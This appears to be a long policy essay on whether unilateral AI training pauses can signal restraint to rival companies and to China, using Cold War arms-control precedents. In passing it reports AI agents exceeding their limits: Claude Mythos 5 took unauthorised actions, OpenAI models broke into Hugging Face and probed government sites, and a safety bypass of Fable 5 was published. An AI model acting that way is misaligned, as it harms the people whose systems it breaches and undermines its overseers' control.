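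Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume. Preparing to test didn't break the moratorium and was hard to detect, so a side that prepared secretly could gain months on one that had let its test sites run down. An AI company could similarly prepare during a pause in training and start a large run the day it withdraws from the pause.

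Khrushchev gave a different reason, that the Western powers were threatening war over his proposal for a German peace treaty (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). The crisis was real, since East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. He may also have expected the moratorium to end anyway. An official history in the ICAAD archive acknowledges that Kennedy was already studying whether to resume testing. A leader who thinks the other side is about to break a pause has good reason to break it first, even if he would prefer that both sides keep it.

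Khrushchev's decision to resume testing damaged his reputation. Protesters in many countries turned on the Soviet Union, and a Nigerian trade unionist asked in Time how the decision fitted with Moscow's support for African campaigns against French tests in the Sahara. Khrushchev evidently thought the weapons were worth the damage. Still, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had gone almost three years without a test, longer than Gorbachev's later unilateral moratorium lasted.

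### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The government destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched, and began converting laboratories to cancer research. It gave up a whole class of weapons, though it considered them of little military use.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak and that its scientists altered plague bacteria so that standard medical tests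 could not detect them. The article covers *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen of the scientists involved.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that every scientist interviewed from the programme's secret laboratories had attended KGB briefings where they were told that the Americans were cheating. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained of the visit's "superficiality". The visit could show only that work had stopped at that site, so Soviet officials could suppose it had moved to universities and companies. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed them from the British draft.

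However, Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had closed its programme. Other Soviet figures had reasons to encourage doubt about the closure. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, which the Soviet government had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said the Communist Party would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, needed an argument against colleagues who considered it useless. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened those colleagues' case. Some Soviet officials were therefore receptive to the signal, but they lost the argument. Managers at an AI company could likewise tell their engineers that a rival's pause was a trick, whether or not they believed it themselves.

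Some Soviet leaders also seem to have seen the end of the American programme as an opportunity. Leitenberg lists it as a chance to gain a unilateral advantage in slides from the University of Maryland (2013). An adversary that had abandoned its own research and didn't know about the Soviet work would be poorly prepared to defend itself. Brezhnev reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that they would use better relations to obtain Western credit and technology while continuing "massive military programs".

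American intelligence had made it easier for the Soviet Union to disbelieve Nixon's announcement. From about 1965 the FBI and the army used double agents, including the Soviet military intelligence officer Dmitri Polyakov, to feed the Soviet Union false information about biological weapons. After the announcement, the false information included a claim that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The deception continued until mid-1971, when someone at an FBI briefing alerted Nixon's national security staff. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, points out that stopping the messages could not undo them, because few spies would believe a notice that their earlier information was false.

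According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. It may also have led to a large expansion of anthrax production. But Leitenberg found no mention of it in the available Politburo papers or in accounts of the 1971 decision, and none of his informants had heard of it. The scientists' ambitions and the military's interest in new technology probably mattered more. Even so, the American government discredited its own signal for a year and a half because one part didn't know what another was doing.

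The first major defector from the Soviet programme described it to British and American officials in 1989. They raised it privately with Moscow, and the public had no official confirmation until Boris Yeltsin admitted the cheating in 1992. It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the country never completed a long-range missile to carry these weapons, and Leitenberg remains unsure whom it meant to attack. The programme killed at least 68 Soviet citizens when anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Nixon's decision allowed a rival to cheat, but it is hard to show that the United States would have been safer with its own biological weapons.

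### The silence about nuclear fission

Soviet officials wrongly inferred that the United States had a secret biological programme, but an earlier inference of the same kind had been right. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible, so that Nazi Germany could not use them. A group in Paris refused and published. In 1940, American physicists set up a voluntary system for withholding sensitive papers, and the subject soon disappeared from their journals.

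While serving in the army in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals, found no articles on nuclear research and concluded that the West was working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to recommend building one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, but no Americans responded, though the finding should have interested them. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, later called this lack of response one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the West was working on a bomb, as the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books relates.

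The physicists had withheld their papers but continued their research, so Flerov interpreted their silence correctly. His letter may have mattered less than the legend suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had been reporting on British and American efforts since soon after the German invasion in June 1941, and that these reports drew the Kremlin's interest. If an AI developer stops publishing its methods, a rival may take the missing papers as evidence of a breakthrough and speed up, even if the developer has slowed down.

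## Restraint as a signal between American companies

Flerov worked out from foreign journals alone that the Americans were building a bomb. American AI companies know far more about one another, because they recruit from the same pool of researchers and sell to many of the same customers. Amodei's "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's careful practices, depends on these connections.

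### How a careful practice is supposed to spread

In his November essay, Amodei describes three ways Anthropic can influence the industry. Other companies can use safety techniques that Anthropic has published. They may copy a responsible practice because it attracts talented people. The public can also oversee the whole industry better when Anthropic publishes detailed risk analyses. He adds that the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

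His evidence comes mostly from recruitment, where he has watched other companies adopt a practice after losing candidates over it. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that candidates exaggerate. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit in there, so they praise its practices. The company they turned down then overestimates how much recruits care about those practices.

A slower pace is harder to spread this way. Some researchers would rather work at a cautious company, but most customers want the best model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable competitor.

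Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Its models show competitors what is possible, and investors pay those competitors to catch up. But he says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz treats this as a reason not to lead, since a company that can influence others from second place has no need to develop AI so fast. Amodei replies that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, because it has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't, or had no choice.

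### Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By February 2023 Microsoft had put an OpenAI model into its search engine and Google had announced its own chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March. Its restraint had delayed the chatbot race by a few months at most, and ChatGPT had meanwhile gained an estimated 100 million users.

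Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude was a poor test of signalling because the company didn't explain it publicly until its rivals had launched their chatbots. OpenAI's executives reportedly hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that another company would release a chatbot first. If Anthropic had told them it was holding back, it would also have revealed that it had a working chatbot, and they might have hurried even more.

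Anthropic, by contrast, publicised its restraint with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It warned that the effects of a public release on economies and national security "could be severe", according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, while selected organisations and its own staff could still use it.

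After someone published a way around Fable 5's safety controls on 10 June, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos. The Next Web reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees and that the company had to switch off both models for every customer worldwide. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws. A rival might conclude that a company invites government restrictions by calling its own model dangerous, although officials cited the published technique and not Anthropic's earlier warnings.

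OpenAI kept building models that were good at hacking. In July, during an internal test, several of them broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic hadn't slowed its own research or given anyone else a reason to slow theirs, so this doesn't show that OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. The government moved closer to Anthropic's practice than any rival did. Semafor describes an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show certain powerful models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Officials may have had Mythos in mind, but they had other reasons to want to see models early.

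### The summer pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by a British government institute.

Anthropic made visible sacrifices when it paused some of its AI training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, assigned pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work, and stopped developing new product features. But it announced the pause only afterwards, so OpenAI can't have been responding to it. Both companies had just lost control of their own models, and each would probably have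 paused even if the other had not existed.

Employees may have had more influence than rivals. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter, but wanted the next pause to come before an accident. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies were still pausing case by case.

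### From the September essay to the November delay

Companies took each of the steps below without waiting for a rival to agree.

| When | Step | What the company gave up | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | OpenAI admitted assessors in November, with narrower access |
| 12 September | OpenAI puts off its stock market listing | Money from public investors this year | Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November |
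| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training for the second time | One training run, which it abandoned | None announced a pause in reply |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | None had announced a similar delay by early December |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day waiting period | Two weeks of research use of each new frontier model | None had announced one by early December |
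| 30 November | Anthropic says it is moving over 100 technical staff to safety work | Much of their work on capabilities | None announced a transfer in reply, though OpenAI had shifted resources to safety in August |

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timetable of the responses to Amodei's first essay, which he published at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

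None of these endorsements committed anyone to training less. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. Of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, Anthropic took only the first on its own, by agreeing to admit embedded evaluators. The second, industry-wide limits on the pace of progress, would need other companies and the government.

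Altman soon promised to admit evaluators too, and OpenAI named its first evaluators two months later. This is the best example from 2026 of one company's practice spreading to another, and it fits Amodei's theory well. Admitting evaluators is a small burden compared with slowing down, the public could see whether OpenAI had copied Anthropic, and OpenAI kept control of the terms.

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 looks like a bigger sacrifice. Altman said that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic, as Karpf pointed out that month, so it may have had other reasons to wait. Delaying a listing also doesn't slow training unless the company runs short of money.

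**Sacks's dare.** Late that Saturday night David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. He had attacked Amodei's plans for regulation before, as Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reported in August. (DMVs are the state offices that license American drivers, and few people enjoy visiting them.)

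Sacks's request for a costly signal was reasonable, because a company that wants rules only to hamper its competitors has no reason to slow down before the rules exist. But it was an odd request from Sacks, who had spent the day spreading the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies might refuse because they saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. But if assurance would be enough to get them to slow down, they are in an assurance game, where a believable first step can help.

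On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its latest models, its second such pause, after its agents had again acted beyond their instructions. The pause also covered testing and any use of those models with outside tools, but ChatGPT and the service for software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more alignment work.

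OpenAI set its own condition for resuming training, that it feel confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again in future. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reported President Trump's view that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The companies could therefore expect little help from the White House in getting the whole industry to slow down.

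This could be read as an answer to Sacks, since it came 13 days after his dare and OpenAI didn't wait for any law. But OpenAI was repairing a fault, as a factory might stop a line that had injured somebody, and a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. Competitors learned that OpenAI would stop when something went wrong, but much less about whether it would accept a competitive disadvantage when nothing had.

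The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the only collective step of the autumn. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Advocating inspection doesn't oblige any company to accept it, and inspection doesn't slow anyone down, so the accord gave a company considering a pause no assurance that its competitors would pause too.

### Antitrust law and the advantage of acting alone

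Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety together. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

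The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to sell a worse product or delay a release could qualify. A company may still decide by itself to slow down. It also doesn't break the Act just by doing what its rivals do, since the Supreme Court requires evidence of an actual agreement. Three executives who praise a competitor's essay on the day it appears haven't obviously agreed to anything, so subscribers suing them would probably need to find private messages that show an agreement.

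Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers which had justified its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would be unsafe. Companies that agreed to train more slowly could argue that the danger they want to prevent is greater and better documented, but a court might still rule against them.

Conditional offers are especially suspect under antitrust law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, although the rival had agreed to nothing, and Valassis settled. An AI company that publicly promised to stop training if two named competitors stopped would be making a similar offer. A judge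 might well treat an offer meant to prevent a catastrophe differently from one about coupon prices. Still, the company's lawyers would much prefer an unconditional delay like Anthropic's.

A waiver might solve this, but competitors could also use it to agree on things unrelated to safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption and favoured guidance from regulators.

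### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic's six-week delay differs from the earlier pauses because no accident forced it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one prompted the decision. If that is true, this was the kind of pause Roon had asked for, and it is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than anything either company did in the summer.

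*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic was ready to postpone the run further if necessary. The company announced the 14-day waiting period, the staff transfers and the paused launches at the same time.

OpenAI published its own statement within hours. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that his company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. Besides its evolving limits on superintelligence, OpenAI proposed that developers should be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, read OpenAI's statement as a fancy way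 of saying there are no limits.

Downes is a little harsh, because a company that had to prove its safeguards at each threshold could get stuck at one. But OpenAI also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and it did not match the six-week delay. Altman pointed instead to the pause in September. He had a point, since one reader of StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. By that estimate, the two companies had made similar sacrifices and OpenAI had gone first, though neither had acted in exchange for the other's sacrifice.

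It is too soon to say that rivals ignored Anthropic. A competitor would need more than a few days to postpone a training run, and might not announce the delay.

### How much time the steps buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how these measures would change when dangerous AI arrives. His group models how AI systems speed up AI research, then compares when two milestones arrive with and without a restriction. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. His figures are medians of very wide ranges.

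| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, its staff can improve their methods and run experiments on the chips they would otherwise have used for pretraining, and the run that starts in January can use everything they have learned since November.

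A waiting period does more because its delays accumulate. Each new model reaches the researchers late, so they build its successor late. Lifland's longer estimates generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's rule covers only a model that "advances the frontier", so the company could lose much less time by improving its models in steps too small to count.

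Other restrictions would delay AI much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that the most dangerous phase of self-improvement would come a year later if companies could spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable from January 2027. In their made-up example of a company today, the share is 64%. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) explain that a cap slows research at once, while a waiting period brings more of its benefit later. They would ideally use both.

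All these numbers depend on the forecasters' belief that AI will soon do most AI research. Someone who expects human researchers, chips or data to remain the bottleneck would expect a waiting period to achieve less. A delayed pretraining run might matter more in that case, because staff would have fewer ways to make up the lost time.

Amodei's six weeks, which he calls "very substantial", and Lifland's two or three days measure different things. Amodei is measuring the time until Anthropic has its next model, and customers who want the best one may go elsewhere in the meantime. Lifland is measuring the time until AI becomes dangerous. A competitor judging Anthropic's sincerity should look at the commercial loss, which could be large. Lifland's figure is more relevant to whether the race has slowed, and it gives the competitor little reason to relax. Outsiders can confirm the late start much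 more easily than the waiting period, even though Lifland expects the waiting period to achieve several times as much.

### Self-interest and the replies

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would make everyone adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The company's earlier decision to drop its pledge to pause partly supports this. Berkowitz suggests a motive that all the companies share. With elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pressing for a forced pause, a slowdown they designed themselves may have been their best protection against a harsher one.

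The charge fits September better than November. Anthropic's delay and waiting period don't bind competitors, so they can't burden them. Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company seeking convenient rules would more likely ask for a mild federal law that overrode state laws. Anthropic could still gain if smaller companies can't afford to comply, but that wouldn't make it wrong about the rules.

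Anthropic's listing gives sceptics a stronger argument. Karpf observed in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and the company sold its shares in November and published the second essay less than two weeks later. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. If investors reward a company for announcing restraint, the announcement isn't costly, and an opportunist would make it too.

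One morning's trading can't settle this. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, so the news on 30 November was mostly the essay, the waiting period and the proposed law. AI shares had fallen in September, when the whole industry seemed likely to slow down. Investors may have decided that 14 days and six weeks were too short to hurt profits, and Lifland's estimate implies that they were also too short to affect capabilities much.

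The suspicion that Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs is harder to dismiss, because only the company's earlier schedule could refute it. Another of StanislavKrym's readers noticed that the delay ends around when the new Congress sits, and worried that it was a feint. One commenter countered by pointing to the staff transfers. A company that was only waiting for its next run would have little reason to take senior people off capabilities work, so the delay and the transfers together are more convincing than the delay alone.

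A second commenter argued that Anthropic wouldn't fake a pause at this stage, because it would lose other people's trust for a very small gain. The commenter thought it might do so when superintelligence was only months away and a short lead could be decisive.

That defence offers rivals little reassurance. Anyone who uses it to argue that a small pause is believable must concede that the same company might cheat when a pause mattered most.

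The commenter who pointed to the staff transfers also explained why Anthropic doesn't stop. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that others would slow down in response, and it depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own carefulness. If OpenAI's managers think they are the careful ones, they can use the same reasoning to conclude that they should keep going too.

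## Restraint as a signal to China

When American developers say that someone less careful would take their place if they stopped, they often mean a Chinese company. They would have less to fear if a pause persuaded Chinese developers to slow down too. But the "race to the top" works through job candidates who choose between American companies. It puts little pressure on companies in Beijing or Hangzhou, which recruit mostly in China and answer to the Chinese government.

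### A private company addressing a state

An American pause has several audiences in China, and each would look for something different in it.

| Audience | What it could do in reply | What it would look for in an American pause |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Order a national slowdown, or authorise talks about one | Signs that the US government is holding back too |
| Ministries | Write safety and export rules, and negotiate | Any link between the slowdown and restrictions on China |
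| Companies | Postpone a model, or move staff to safety work | A later release date for the models they compete with and copy |
| Scientists and advisers | Recommend limits, or argue against them | Evidence that the danger is real |

The Party leadership matters most because it can overrule everyone else, and a company's training schedule is unlikely to impress it. President Xi Jinping has to worry about what the United States as a whole can do, which hardly changes if Anthropic waits six weeks and its American competitors don't. When Kennedy promised to stop atmospheric testing, he controlled every American bomb, whereas Amodei runs one of several companies and can't bind the others, let alone the government.

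American politicians contradicted Amodei within days of his September essay. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also said it was important to stay ahead. A Chinese official could therefore believe Amodei's essay and still conclude that the United States was racing.

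### How much lead there is to spend

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks this "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because those projects would take risks with alignment and might give China military dominance.

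If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, American developers can gain only as many months for safety work as they are ahead, just like a single company that pauses alone. This is true whether they slow down or stop. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and halve their pace. The gap closes by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped completely.

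Estimates of that lead range from weeks to a year. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve months. Parrack (2026) puts it at a few months in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that it had apparently shrunk to weeks after Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns the newspaper Chow writes for. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found a 2.7% gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models.

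Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The gap between released models narrows when a Chinese company launches one and widens at the next American launch, and Chow was writing a few days after two Chinese launches. Stanford's figure is a percentage, not a length of time, and when the best models answer nearly every question on a test, two of them can score almost the same although one is much better at harder work. Public tests also leave out the models that staff at American companies use before release, and they may overstate the ability of a model trained on a stronger one's answers. Amodei needs a lead long enough to make slowing down safe but short enough to make export controls urgent, so it is hard to say which way his interests would bias him.

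The gap in computing power is much wider. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much as China. Parrack says nine times. An estimate in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* gives the United States about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%, a ratio of seven to one. Nobody can count precisely, because Chinese companies also rent machines abroad and use smuggled chips.

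Parrack concludes from the chip figures that the United States could slow down without falling behind. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so at equal capability the American company would work perhaps 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that rushing can itself cause delays, as when OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

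This is a good answer to the fear that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it depends on the chip advantage lasting. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips in a way American companies couldn't. The answer also assumes that computing power determines who leads. Bauschard asks what the two countries are competing to lead in, since one might have AI that is better at mathematics while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles.

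Bauschard also cites a warning from FP Analytics that a large American lead could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to building AI as generally capable as people, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A slower American pace could make them feel less pressure to act quickly, even if no Chinese company slowed down in return.

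### Chinese officials, advisers and newspapers

Official Chinese statements have been milder than the headlines about them. Qi quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who on 14 September responded to talk of a slowdown by calling for open and inclusive development and warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That was a rebuke, but Guo didn't say whether China would consider a slower pace. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as an attempt to preserve American supremacy, but Qi attributes that accusation to individual experts, not to Guo.

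Chinese officials accept that AI could get out of control. Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to address the risk that AI escapes control. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

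An essay in *Qiushi* may matter more than anything Anthropic has done, even though it isn't a government decision and doesn't commit any company to waiting. Even a rival that wants to win alone may stop if it comes to fear its own models, and Party officials are more likely to learn that fear from their own journal than from an American chief executive.

Qi's article, published on 16 September in the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, argued that the American companies asking for a slowdown and the politicians refusing one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the companies needed an excuse because their huge investments hadn't given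 them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way they would treat those countries.

These are the opinions of three commentators a nationalist newspaper chose to quote. But David Sacks had voiced much the same suspicion in Washington four days earlier, so it can't be dismissed as Chinese propaganda. Ma's prediction was specific enough to test. OpenAI abandoned a training run nine days later, and Anthropic postponed one in November. Ma could fairly reply that six weeks is too short to count.

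On the day Qi's article appeared, the British website UnHerd published the opposite complaint, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). The plan can look like either a gift to China or an attempt to contain it because it has two parts. Leavy's headline is about slowing down at home, while Qi emphasises Amodei's requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

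Chinese researchers discussed the November essays in public on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong held by universities from that city, Beijing and Singapore. Faisal, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," Gao said, and China shouldn't accept restrictions on it because of "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and markets, rather than a few company chiefs, to set the pace. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, which has strict safety requirements and still innovates.

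Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious, warning that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. All three men are influential, and Gao advises the government, but none was announcing its policy. Xinhua, the state news agency, mentioned trustworthy AI and international cooperation in its report on the forum, but not the argument about slowing down.

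Gao also made an exception that American developers might build on. He would restrict systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives. These resemble the self-improving AI that Amodei wants speed limits for, which the panel spent much of its time discussing. Gao might accept a rule about models that build their successors more readily than a general delay in training, which he would probably see as a restriction on development.

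### Export controls and what a pause means in Beijing

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Anthropic supports the restrictions. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company suggested that the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip rules and acted against distillation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

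In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei explained how export controls could make restraint possible. He accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. But he said export controls could create a margin, and if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that making its systems safe.

A Chinese official doing the same sums would see little sacrifice in an American pause. If the Americans are nine months ahead and lose six weeks to a pause, while chip controls delay Chinese companies by three months over the same period, the American lead grows to ten and a half months. A government that wanted to dominate China would gladly accept that exchange, so the official couldn't tell from the pause whether the United States wanted dominance or a safer world. The Soviet government could have reasoned the same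 way when Carter cancelled a bomber and ordered cruise missiles.

The history of the controls makes this reading more tempting. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American experts who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about AI misuse in general came to focus on misuse by China. Policymakers then tried to speed up American companies and slow down Chinese ones. Chinese officials have therefore heard warnings about AI safety alongside trade restrictions for about four years.

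Anthropic's latest pause sends a similarly mixed signal. According to Faisal, the company is using it to protect its model weights and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Leaving those issues unfixed would be irresponsible, and Chinese spies are among the people the company has to keep out. But a Chinese company that hoped to copy the model will see the pause partly as an effort to stop it from doing so.

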